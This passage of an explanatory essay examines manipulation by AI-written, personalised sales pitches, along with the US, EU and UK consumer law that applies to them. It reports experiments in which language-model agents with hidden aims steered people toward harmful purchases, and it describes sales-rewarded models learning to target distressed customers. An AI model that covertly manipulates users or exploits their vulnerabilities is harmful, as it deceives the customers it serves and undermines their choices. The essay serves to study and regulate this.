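No customer knows everything that shapes a choice, so the account needs a limit on how much must be visible to them. Susser and colleagues answer that people rely on reasonable assumptions about why a message is there, and that a manipulator undermines these assumptions. Smokers can guess why a cigarette packet carries a frightening picture. If they learned that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to put it there, they would rightly feel manipulated.

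The US legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an influence manipulative, whether or not it is secret, to the extent that it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. By this definition, reminding someone that a bill is due is not manipulation, subliminal advertising clearly is, and redesigning a website to attract customers to the most expensive products is borderline. A seller can also manipulate by making a real feature of a product seem far more important than it is. In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, a summary of his 2025 book, Sunstein adds hiding crucial information as another form of manipulation.

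*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation as an attempt to move someone's beliefs, attention, desires or emotions away from certain ideals. Under these ideals, a person's beliefs are true, they attend to the relevant ones, their desires match what they think they have most reason to do, and their emotions fit the situation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, classes this as a theory of trickery because the victim ends up in a faulty mental state.

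Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, looks at the manipulator's attitude instead. An action is manipulative if someone

- wants another person to do, think or feel something and picks a method to bring that about, and
- doesn't care whether the method reveals to that person any reasons they have for doing it.

This kind of manipulation can be completely open. Klenk invents Zaire, an expert in online marketing who sees more and more ads for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and that the advertisers want her money. She had no plans for children, but the ads begin to make her doubt that decision.

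Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, a sneaky car salesman stops being a manipulator as soon as the buyer sees through him. Whether he is manipulating then depends on how alert the buyer is, which could encourage governments to educate shoppers instead of restraining sellers. Susser and colleagues have a partial answer, because they use a separate term, "manipulative practices", for strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. The salesman's trick would count as one even when it fails.

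### Four pitches for the same tent

To compare the accounts, suppose a shop could send a parent any of four messages about the same family tent. The tent is in stock and roughly as good as its rivals.

- The leak pitch: "In your review, you said your last tent leaked at the seams. This one has taped seams and sleeps four." The review helped to put this tent at the top of the ranking.
- The paid pitch: "You bought hiking boots for your children, so we picked this tent for you." The shop picked it because the manufacturer paid.
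- The guilt pitch: "Your children are only young once. Don't let them miss another summer outdoors." The shop sends this to everyone who buys children's clothes.
- The late-night pitch: "The children need something to look forward to. This tent can be with you tomorrow." The customer recently ordered a book on telling children about a separation and has been browsing after midnight. The shop's system has found that such customers buy more at that hour, so it sends the message at one in the morning.

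None of these philosophers discusses these pitches, but their definitions give fairly clear verdicts.

| Is it manipulation? | Susser and colleagues | Sunstein | Noggle | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak pitch | No | No | No | Depends on how the shop chose the wording |
| Paid pitch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Guilt pitch | No, if the customer sees the pressure | To some degree | Yes | Yes |
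| Late-night pitch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four accounts condemn the late-night pitch, even though its claims are accurate. The customer doesn't know why the message came at that moment, when careful thought was hardest. Noggle describes a similar case. Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that she may lose her job, because she is easier to bully into agreeing when she is anxious. The risk to her job is real, but it has nothing to do with the holidays. Similarly, worry about the separation makes a tent seem more urgent than it is. Klenk would add that the shop chose the hour because it increases sales, although the hour has no bearing on whether the customer should buy a tent.

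The paid pitch is manipulative because its stated reason gives the customer a false belief about why they are seeing the tent, which makes the shop's choice look like advice. A "Sponsored" label would reveal the payment, but "so we picked this tent for you" would still be false. The label may also fail to alert many customers to the steering, since few people in the Princeton bookshop recognised it even with labels and a warning.

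The accounts differ on the guilt pitch. Susser and colleagues think that a person who knows someone is trying to make them feel guilty can weigh that fact like any other. If they give in, they have acted for a bad reason, but the decision was theirs. Noggle would ask whether guilt is appropriate, and missing a camping trip hardly wrongs a child. Klenk considers open guilt trips one of the main reasons to reject the view that manipulation must be hidden.

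Personalisation narrows this disagreement. Suppose the shop has tested twenty lines on a customer and found that appeals to guilt work best. The customer can see the appeal to guilt in the message without knowing that the shop selected it for them. The influence is partly hidden, so Susser and colleagues would have grounds to call it manipulation too.

Klenk's account implies that the leak pitch isn't manipulative if a person wrote it to tell the customer something useful. But it is manipulative if it came from a model trained only to raise sales, because the shop would have sent any other line that sold better, whether or not it gave the customer a reason. This holds even though the pitch is true, relevant and leads to a dry night's sleep. Klenk accepts surprising results like this because he doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition and suspects that it is often permissible, for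 example when parents deal with young children.

Klenk's account could cover most advertising, so it is a poor guide to which messages a shop should withdraw. It is more useful for judging how a shop builds its system. A shop that rewards the system only for clicks is indifferent to the customer's reasons in Klenk's sense. Setting a strict minimum for accuracy and relevance is at least a start on caring about those reasons.

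### When nobody planned the tactic

The late-night pitch is easiest to condemn if a marketing manager thought of it, but a model rewarded for sales could learn by trial and error to send the same message at the same hour. Models have learned in a similar way during training to single out susceptible users.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, examine manipulation that no designer intended. They describe it by four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence something if a path of cause and effect runs from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. In the late-night pitch, the path is

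message → customer's worry → purchase → reward

A designer can try to remove the incentive by limiting what the system can do, for instance by restricting it to sending messages at set hours.

An incentive doesn't guarantee that the system will act on it, so Carroll and colleagues consider intent separately. They stress that this doesn't attribute a mind to the software. Under one definition they cite, by Ashton, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. A system that predicts the chance of a sale at each hour and earns a reward for sales seems to meet all four conditions for intending the sale. It doesn't meet them for intending to exploit distress if it has no measure of distress and has only learned that a certain message, sent at a late hour to customers with certain orders,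 goes with more purchases.

This is a problem for Susser and colleagues, who hold that the hidden influence must be intentional. If nobody at the shop knew what the system had learned, there may be no manipulator, although the customer's experience is the same. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that intention can be attributed to an AI system from its designers' aims, the purpose of the product or its foreseeable effects. Klenk's account doesn't require attributing intention to the system if the company trained the model to make sales and never checked how it made them, because the company's indifference is enough to make the pitch manipulative.

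Harm is also difficult to establish, because it depends on what the pitch is compared with. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. If the parent would otherwise have gone to bed and bought nothing, the late-night pitch may have cost them money they needed. If they would have bought a worse tent the next day, the pitch left them better off. Carroll and colleagues point out that choosing the comparison involves a value judgement. They suggest asking people in advance how they want a system to influence them, and afterwards whether they approve of the result. A shop could ask customers whether it may time messages by their past orders, though it would have a financial interest in ignoring a refusal.

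### What a purchase history gives away

The late-night pitch works only if the system can pick out customers in trouble, and purchase histories contain many clues. Blood sugar test strips suggest diabetes, prenatal vitamins suggest a pregnancy, and a prayer book suggests a religion. Money trouble may show up as a switch to smaller packs and cheaper brands, along with a guide to getting out of debt. Older recommender systems could respond to such patterns without naming them. A language model can put them into words, because the link between prenatal vitamins and pregnancy is common knowledge in its training text. Reviews make this easier, since customers sometimes mention a diagnosis or a lost job outright.

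Platforms can look for people's moods as well as facts about them. Susser and colleagues describe a 2017 Australian newspaper report on a leaked Facebook strategy document. According to the report, Facebook could work out from posts, pictures and other activity when young people felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless", and advertisers could use this to reach teenagers as young as 14. Facebook called the report misleading and said the analysis was not for targeting ads.

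Philosophers writing about manipulation tend to assume that companies can find people's weaknesses, but how often a model identifies them correctly from real orders is an empirical question. Attempts to infer personality from online behaviour have a poor record, which is a reason for caution. A box of test strips is much stronger evidence of diabetes than a pair of boots is of open-mindedness, though the strips may be for someone else.

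Gifts and shared accounts cause more errors than one might expect, because most customers don't have the trait in question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of a shop's 10,000 customers are pregnant and 60% of them buy prenatal vitamins. Only 1% of the other 9,800 buy them, for a partner or a daughter, or because someone else uses the account. Then

share of buyers who are pregnant = 120 / (120 + 98) = 55%

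so the shop would be wrong about almost half of the buyers.

More evidence may not help the shop tell whether the account holder is pregnant. A man who buys vitamins for his pregnant wife may also buy her a maternity pillow. Suppose half of the pregnant buyers and half of the 98 others order one. The shop is left with 60 pregnant customers and 49 others, which is still 55%. It can now be more confident that somebody is pregnant, but not that it is the account holder. The pillow would be strong evidence of that if the other buyers rarely ordered one.

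A wrong guess can make a pitch useless or upsetting. The book about separation may have been for a sister, or for a teacher's classroom. A correct guess can also do harm, for instance if a pitch for a pram appears on a shared family tablet before the customer has told anyone. A pitch based on a wrong guess can still be manipulative. Zaire had no plans for children when the baby ads started, but they still had an effect.

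### The case for the seller

Defenders of personalised pitches can fairly say that sellers have always tried to persuade. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites the philosophers Robert Arrington, who argued in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates its audience, and Michael Phillips, who argued in 1997 that critics vastly overestimate its power over consumers. Experiments that found little benefit from tailoring a message also support the defenders' case. Sunstein thinks some commercial manipulation is fairly benign and can even be fun, and Susser and colleagues acknowledge that people may tolerate more influence as shoppers than as voters.

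Personalisation can also help the buyer. The pitch about leaks saves a parent from comparing the seams of thirty tents, and the parent's decision would be no freer if the pitch left out the reason.

Jeong and colleagues make the most ambitious version of this defence for P4LM, their model for film pitches. They write that such models are meant to set out an item's genuine merits for a particular user, not to "convince" users in the traditional sense. They add that the text should cover drawbacks and should be appealing only if it meets the other criteria. A shop that followed these principles would be hard to accuse of manipulation under any of the four accounts, except possibly Klenk's.

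However, P4LM's training doesn't enforce the principles. None of its four rewards requires a pitch to mention a drawback, so one that leaves out every weakness can still score well. A pitch also earns reward for its appeal even when its accuracy is low. The principles also rely on the recommended item being the one with the highest predicted value for the user, which stops being true when someone pays for the recommendation.

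A shop is responsible for choosing wording that exploits its customers' weaknesses, even though any wording would influence them. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers a similar defence of manipulation with an example. A man on his way to a job interview can't avoid bumping into people in a crowded subway carriage, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

Personalised pitches are also less like traditional selling than they seem. In 2014 the legal scholar Ryan Calo argued that digital commerce changes the relationship between buyer and seller. As Carroll and colleagues summarise it, companies with detailed data about individuals may be able to limit consumers' ability to pursue their own interests rationally. Calo calls this "nudging for profit". One of his examples is persuasion profiling, in which a company tailors its advertising to each person.

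A shop that uses purchase histories may have years of records and the results of every earlier message, while the customer can't tell which records influenced the pitch. A market trader can judge customers only by what they say and how they look, and the customers can judge the trader too. Knowing that shops want to sell is usually enough to put people on their guard against a poster, but they can't tell from this that a particular shop waited until one in the morning to send its pitch.

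Writing a separate text for each customer also removes a protection that public advertising provided. When everyone sees the same poster, a competitor can object to it and a friend can point out the trick, but only one customer sees the late-night pitch. Carroll and colleagues report a warning from another legal scholar, Willis, that companies may generate so many versions that they can't monitor them all or recover them later. The argument that sellers have always used persuasion is therefore a good defence of the leak pitch, which the customer can check against their own review and the specification, but not of a pitch that works only as long as the customer doesn't know why they received it.

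### Advisers with a hidden aim

Experiments show that a language model with a hidden aim can change what people choose, even without elaborate tactics. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 233 people, some making hypothetical purchases and others dealing with emotional problems. Each shopping task had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that didn't exist or was far more than the person needed. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI agent.

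One agent had instructions to serve the user. Another had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option. A third had a hidden aim and a list of manipulation techniques from psychology.

| Shopping tasks | Serves the user | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Found the agent helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
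| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful switches, 62.3% for the agent with the hidden aim and 35.8% for the agent that served the user, but the gap is large in both versions.

The list of techniques made no significant difference to the switches, so the hidden aim accounted for most of the effect. The agent that had the list favoured the milder techniques. In the shopping tasks, 29.8% of its replies tried to make the user feel good and 23.1% diverted attention, while 3.9% contained made-up information and 2.4% used guilt. As in the Princeton bookshop, a rule against false statements would have caught very little. Participants weren't asked whether they suspected a motive, so more of them may have been suspicious than the table suggests.

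Sabour and colleagues also examined who was most susceptible. In the shopping tasks, people with lower self-esteem were significantly more likely to move to a harmful option. Unemployed people and those with greater trust in AI also appeared more likely to do so, but those results could be due to chance. If the link with self-esteem is real, a shop that could infer low self-esteem from someone's orders would have a commercial reason to do so.

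The trial probably overstates how much a shop's pitch could influence people, because nobody spent any money and some of the harmful options were worse than anything a reputable shop would stock. The comparison also overstates the effect of the hidden aim, because part of the gap comes from the other agent actively helping people find the best option, which the manipulated groups' agents did not do. On the other hand, the effect could be larger outside the trial, because the researchers excluded people with health conditions that might make them vulnerable, and the agents had no purchase histories.

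*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) is closer to real decisions than earlier work. It describes experiments on finance, health and public policy in the US, the UK and India, with real stakes for participants. The researchers measure separately how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether those tactics change what people believe and do. Shops would need both measurements, because a model that often tries to manipulate customers and fails would look harmless in sales figures, but Klenk would still object to it.

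Another approach is to expose the tactic during the conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, and tests whether disclosing manipulation in the interface can reduce its effect on people's beliefs. In a shop, such an interface could show a customer that a manufacturer had paid for the tent's position, or that the message came at one in the morning because of a book they had ordered. It would help less with the guilt pitch, where the customer can already see the pressure.

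## What consumer law requires

Most of the law that applies to a personalised pitch is older than language models. It regulates what traders tell consumers, and a shop cannot escape it by having software write the text. Suppose a shop sends this pitch to a parent:

> You bought hiking boots for your children, so we picked this tent for you. It will keep the whole family dry in the heaviest rain.

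This invented pitch has three faults. The manufacturer rates the tent for light showers, so the rain claim is doubtful. The boots had no influence on the ranking, so the stated reason is false. The shop ranked the tent first because its manufacturer paid, and it does not mention the payment.

### The US test of deception

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 Policy Statement on Deception, the FTC has to show that

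- a claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers
- those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances, and
- the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do.

It does not have to find a customer who was misled, or show that the shop meant to mislead anyone.

The rain claim fails this test easily, because it contradicts the specification and keeping dry is a main reason to buy a tent. The FTC also expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. If the model had guessed correctly that the tent was waterproof, the shop would still have broken this rule.

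"So we picked this tent for you" is a false claim about the shop's own conduct, and the dispute would be over whether it is material. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, but a company can rebut the presumption. The shop could cite the experiments in which tailoring a message to its reader did little to make it more effective. The FTC could answer that a parent who believes the shop matched the tent to the family has less reason to compare it with other tents.

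Hidden payment for a product's ranking has a close precedent in the FTC's 2020 settlement with LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. The FTC alleged that the site presented its rankings as objective while companies paid for better positions. Shoppers expect a shop to want a sale, but a pitch that describes a tent as "picked for you" suggests that nobody paid for its place in the ranking.

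When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand the message. Its 1983 Policy Statement on Deception gives the example of a cure marketed to the terminally ill. The statement does not cover a message written for one person, so the FTC would have to decide how much of a customer's situation to consider.

A first case under section 5 of the FTC Act usually ends in an order to stop, without a fine. Customers cannot sue under the Act themselves, although many can sue under state consumer laws.

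### When a pitch becomes a testimonial

The penalties are higher for fake testimonials, but a personalised pitch is usually neither a testimonial nor an endorsement in US law. The FTC's Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, define an endorsement as a promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the view or experience of someone other than the advertiser. A parent who reads a shop's pitch for a tent knows that it comes from the shop. The FTC's 2024 rule on fake reviews and testimonials is similarly limited to messages that people would take as the opinion or experience of a consumer who has used the product.

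Small changes in wording can make these rules apply to a pitch. "Parents say this tent stays dry in storms" attributes the claim to customers, and if no customer said it, the shop has invented a testimonial. If the line summarises real reviews, the Guides still forbid rewording that distorts the reviewers' opinions. This is a real risk with language models, since those that Alessa and colleagues tested often changed a review's sentiment. An assistant with a human name that writes "I stayed dry in mine all week" would also be giving a false testimonial if customers took it for a person who had used the tent.

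The manufacturer's payment may also make the pitch an endorsement. If the manufacturer is the advertiser, "we picked this tent for you" presents the shop's opinion rather than the advertiser's. The shop would then have to disclose the payment clearly.

The Guides explain how the FTC applies section 5 but are not binding law. Under the 2024 rule, which is binding, a court can impose a penalty of more than $50,000 for each violation if the FTC shows that the company knew, or should have known, that it was doing something the rule prohibits. If each pitch with an invented quotation counted as a separate violation, a thousand of them could in theory lead to penalties of over $50 million.

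### The Rytr case

The FTC's main case on AI-written reviews was against Rytr, which sold a writing assistant with a tool for testimonials and reviews. In its September 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that the tool added specific details unrelated to what the user had typed. A customer who published the result would therefore almost certainly be publishing something false. According to the FTC's case summary, some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews.

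The complaint charged Rytr with deception, for giving its subscribers the means to deceive others, and with unfairness, because the service was likely to fill the market with false reviews. Rytr settled in December 2024 and accepted a ban on offering any service that generates reviews or testimonials.

Two Republican commissioners dissented, objecting that the complaint did not accuse Rytr itself of misrepresenting anything, as the law firm Reed Smith explains in *Rewriting Rytr*. In December 2025, after a change of government, the FTC reopened the case and set the order aside, finding that the alleged facts did not amount to a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. An FTC official quoted in MLex's *US FTC sets aside Rytr order, says it unduly burdens AI innovation* (2025) said that condemning a technology merely because someone could misuse it is inconsistent with the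 law.

The reversal helps companies that sell pitch-writing software more than it helps shops. A shop that sends the tent pitch makes the rain claim in its own name, so the dissenters' objection does not apply to it. The FTC also wrote to companies to stress that they must comply with the 2024 rule. The law firm Fox Rothschild interprets this as enforcement shifting from tools that could produce fake reviews to the businesses that publish them (*FTC dismissal of settlement with AI company signals shift in enforcement focus*, 2026).

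### The EU's general rules

The main EU law on the tent pitch is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which every member state has put into national law. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace it, describes the directive as a "general safety net" that covers misleading statements, omissions and aggressive selling. A statement breaks the rules if it is false or likely to deceive the average consumer, and is also likely to lead that consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that going into a shop counts as such a decision, so clicking on the tent probably does too.

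The rules on proof differ from those in the US. Under Article 12 of the directive, a court or authority can require the trader to prove a factual claim, and can treat the claim as false if the evidence is missing or inadequate. For the rain claim, the shop would have to produce a test of the tent.

An authority could make the same demand about the sentence "so we picked this tent for you". A shop that kept no record of what influenced the ranking might lose on this point even if the reason it gave was the real one.

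The directive treats the payment differently depending on where the pitch appears. If the parent had searched for tents, the shop would have broken the directive's blacklist rule against search results that conceal payment for a higher position, and the authority would not need to show that this affected anybody. If the pitch came in an unrequested email, the authority would have to show that the average consumer needed to know about the payment and might have decided differently if told.

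A shop could not defend a false sales pitch by saying that only one person saw it. In a 2015 case, the Court of Justice ruled that a false statement to a single consumer can be a misleading practice, even if the company did not intend to mislead. The Hungarian branch of the cable company UPC had given one customer the wrong end date for a billing period.

The directive is harder to apply to a pitch that is true, such as the late-night pitch that the shop timed for a parent who seemed to be going through a separation. The rules on aggressive selling cover a trader who exploits a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgement, but only if the trader is aware of the misfortune. If a model has only learned that customers with certain orders buy more at night, the shop can say that nobody there knew about a separation.

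### The AI Act's high threshold

The EU's AI Act might seem a better fit for that case. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Here the objective or the effect is enough, so a shop could not rely on its lack of intent alone. But an authority has to establish every link in this chain:

technique → seriously weakened ability to make an informed decision → a decision the person would not otherwise have made → significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it

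A second ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm.

The tent pitch would probably not meet the ban's last condition. A parent who buys a leaky tent loses some money, and EU customers can generally return an online purchase within 14 days. The case would be stronger if repeated pitches drove someone with a gambling debt further into trouble. In guidelines from February 2025, the Commission explained that AI-personalised advertising is not manipulative in itself, and that following consumer and data protection law reduces the risk of breaking the ban. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*.

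The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act make little difference to shops' sales pitches. They give developers of certain high-risk systems until December 2027 to meet their duties, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). The high-risk categories cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but not ordinary sales pitches. The ban on manipulation was already in force.

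The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system took effect on 2 August 2026, as lawmakers did not postpone it. A shopping assistant must therefore disclose that it is an AI system unless this is obvious. The duty does not require it to disclose who paid for a product to be recommended.

### Labels and sensitive purchases

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with payment more directly. It requires online platforms to label each ad as such, name the business behind it and whoever paid, and give the main criteria used to decide who sees it. For the tent pitch, a lawful notice might read "Advertisement, paid for by the manufacturer, shown to parents who have bought outdoor gear". This is the closest EU law comes to requiring a faithful reason, although a label did little to reduce steering in the Princeton bookshop.

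The rule does not cover a shop that sells only its own stock, because such a shop is not an online platform under the DSA, which is aimed at services such as marketplaces that carry other sellers' offers. A text is also an ad only if someone pays the platform to promote it, so a shop that promoted the tent because its warehouse was full or its profit margin was high would not need this label.

Platforms must also explain in their terms and conditions how their recommender systems rank products. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Amazon's store, must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, and keep a public archive of their ads.

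The EU's Digital Services Act bans platforms from targeting ads by profiling people on sensitive data, including data about health, religion and sexual orientation, even if the customer consents. The ban could apply to purchase histories that contain diabetes test strips or a prayer book, even though the shop never recorded the customer's health or religion.

In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even if the customer may be buying them for someone else. A shop's uncertainty about who will use a product is therefore not a complete defence. The ruling does not settle how far this reasoning extends to vitamins or books about illness.

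### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add new rules on digital selling. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had not taken positions on it a day later, when the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) analysed the text. If they adopt it, it will apply 12 months after it enters into force.

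The proposal's most important change for personalised pitches is to the definition of vulnerability. Under the 2005 directive, a group of consumers can be vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. The proposal adds any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a person's judgement. A recent separation could qualify, so an authority could assess the late-night pitch by its effect on people in that situation instead of on the average consumer. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that circumstances can make people vulnerable.

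The proposal would also extend the DSA's ban on ads targeted with sensitive data to traders that are not platforms, such as shops that sell only their own stock. The option preferred in the Commission's impact assessment also included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities in general, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no such ban in the proposal's article on advertising. A debt or a separation is not sensitive data in the legal sense, so a shop could still use evidence of either to choose an ad, subject to the general rules on unfairness.

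Other proposed rules cover AI agents that can buy things for a consumer. Dolejš explains in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that when first using such an agent, consumers would have to choose whether to approve every contract, only certain contracts or none. Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, considers these rules the most innovative part of the proposal. A duty to disclose information is meant to prevent agents from becoming "double agents". The rules would not cover a pitch on its own, but they might cover an assistant that writes a pitch and can also place the order.

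Under the proposal, the Commission could investigate some cross-border cases itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In expert comments in *Digitalregeln*, Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) call the proposal an important update for digital markets if authorities enforce it consistently.

### The United Kingdom

In April 2025, the UK replaced its version of the EU directive with the unfair trading rules of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The new rules follow the old ones closely. The rain claim and the false reason would be misleading actions if they were likely to change the average consumer's decision, and the hidden payment could be a misleading omission. The Act lists consumers' circumstances among the things that can make them vulnerable, so UK law for now goes further than EU law on this point.

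The larger change is in enforcement, because the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) no longer has to take a company to court. It can now decide for itself whether the company broke the law, order compensation and impose a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The CMA still has to show that a practice is unfair. If a case goes to court, the court can require the trader to give evidence for its factual claims.

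*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, the CMA's March 2026 guidance for businesses, lists product recommendations and marketing campaigns among the uses of such agents. As the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out in its summary, a business is responsible for what its agent does, even if another company designed or supplied it. Our tent seller would therefore be responsible for the pitches its model writes.

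The CMA advises businesses to consider labelling an AI agent if customers might otherwise think they are dealing with a person. The guidance is not legally binding, according to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), but it confirms that the same consumer law applies to human and AI sellers.

### Proving what one customer saw

All these rules depend on somebody being able to produce the text, but a personalised pitch may appear once, on one phone, and then disappear. The parent could take a screenshot, but would first have to suspect a problem without knowing what is in the specification or who paid.

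An investigator could open a test account, since the EU's rules on cooperation between consumer authorities allow test purchases under a cover identity. But a new account has no purchase history, so the shop would write a different pitch for it. Building up a realistic history takes months and costs money. The investigator could at least check whether the hiking boots changed the recommendation by comparing two accounts whose histories differed only in that purchase.

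Demanding the shop's own records is more practical. The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena, and can order companies to report on their practices even when it does not suspect a violation. In 2024 it ordered eight companies to explain how they helped businesses set prices using personal data. EU consumer authorities and the CMA can also demand documents and data. The European Commission can require the largest platforms to give it access to their algorithms and explain how they work.

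With access to the records, an authority could check a sample. If a share *p* of all pitches contains a false claim, the chance of finding at least one such pitch among *n* randomly chosen ones is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose one pitch in 500 is false. A shop that sends ten million pitches a day would then send 20,000 false ones, but an investigator who read 100 pitches would have only an 18% chance of finding one. The investigator would need to read about 1,500 to have a 95% chance. Software could check that many quickly, but it would need the product specifications and purchase histories as well as the pitches.

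However, the records may not exist, because none of the laws discussed here clearly requires a shop to keep a copy of every pitch it generates. The DSA's ad archive requirement comes closest, but it applies only to paid ads on the largest platforms, and its rules suit ads with a fixed text better than ads with millions of versions.

To reconstruct a case, an investigator would need the text of the pitch, the purchase history the model received, any payment and the reasons for the ranking, all saved when the customer saw the pitch. Generating the pitch again would not replace these records, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the shop may have replaced the model, the prompt or the ranking system by the time of an investigation.

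However, a pitch that describes a customer's past is personal data, and under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) a company may not keep personal data for longer than necessary. A shop could use this as a reason to delete its pitches quickly. A fixed retention period would be one way to balance this rule against the case for keeping them. For example, ads must stay in the DSA archive for one year after they last appear.

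Under the GDPR, customers can ask a company for a copy of their personal data, and the company normally has a month to reply. If a shop stored its pitch to sell a parent a tent, or a note that the parent belongs to "a family that camps", it would have to hand these over. Californians have a similar right, which includes inferences a company has drawn about them.

### What customers can switch off

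Customers who don't want such pitches have far stronger rights in Europe than in the United States. The GDPR gives people in the EU an absolute right to object to the use of their data for direct marketing, including any profiling connected with it. They do not have to give a reason, and the company cannot weigh its own interests against theirs. The UK kept this right after leaving the EU.

| What the customer wants to stop | US | EU | UK |
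|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing emails | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pitches written from the shop's own purchase records | Generally no | Yes, if they are direct marketing | Yes, if they are direct marketing |
| Profiling in a shop's product ranking | Generally no | Yes, on the largest platforms | No separate right |
| Ads based on data from other companies | In some states | Yes | Yes |

California and several other US states let people opt out of targeted advertising, but these rights mainly cover data that companies share with each other, not a shop's use of its own order records to write a pitch. The parent in the tent example could therefore stop another retailer from sharing its records with the shop, but could not stop the shop from mentioning the boots.

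The scope of the European right is also unclear, because the GDPR does not define direct marketing. An email with the tent pitch clearly qualifies, but if the same text appeared on a product page the parent had opened, the shop might argue that it was part of the service. UK law defines direct marketing as advertising or marketing material directed to particular individuals by whatever means, which seems to cover text written for one logged-in customer.

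A customer who switches off personalised ranking may still get personalised sales text. The DSA option covers how products are matched to customers, but not how messages are tailored to them. To stop the tailoring, the customer would also have to object under the GDPR.

Writing about addictive design in the Digital Fairness Act, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that relying on off switches leaves users to protect themselves from practices that companies have designed and tested. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, which companies made so tiresome that people blamed the law. The Commission had considered requiring companies to turn addictive features off by default, but rejected this partly because of concerns about business models. The choice of default also matters for personalised sales pitches, because most customers keep the default setting,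 and few will look for a switch if they don't know that their old orders shaped the text.

### Whether existing law is enough

Apple, Google and TikTok told the European Commission during its public consultation that existing EU law already covers the harms in question, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, makes a fuller case, presented in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026). It wants the EU to enforce the DSA, the GDPR and existing consumer law consistently before adding to them. It expects several authorities to oversee the same practice under different laws and reach different decisions.

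Its most specific objection is that a company that has to foresee when a customer is vulnerable, for example because of financial distress or addiction, may have to monitor people's behaviour and process sensitive information, which conflicts with the GDPR's principle of collecting as little data as possible.

The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) replies in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* that the DSA and the AI Act are limited in scope, which leaves the 2005 directive as a safety net that "needed to be reworked". It cites a 2022 study for the Commission that found at least one manipulative design on 97% of the most popular websites and apps. Domínguez de Olazábal concedes that existing law already often prohibits such designs, but she argues that regulators have achieved little because they must prove unfairness through a complex assessment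 each time, so outright bans would work better. The Commission's impact assessment estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time.

The tent pitch supports the industry's side of the argument. The 2005 directive already covers the rain claim, the false reason and the hidden payment, and it lets an authority demand proof from the shop, so a further ban on false statements would add little. An authority lacks the text of the pitch and a record of why the tent came first, and without these it could not enforce a new law any better than the existing one.

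The late-night pitch supports the consumer groups' argument. It contains nothing false, the harm is probably too small for the AI Act to apply, and the shop can plausibly deny that it knew about the separation. The proposed definition of vulnerability would help an authority in this case.

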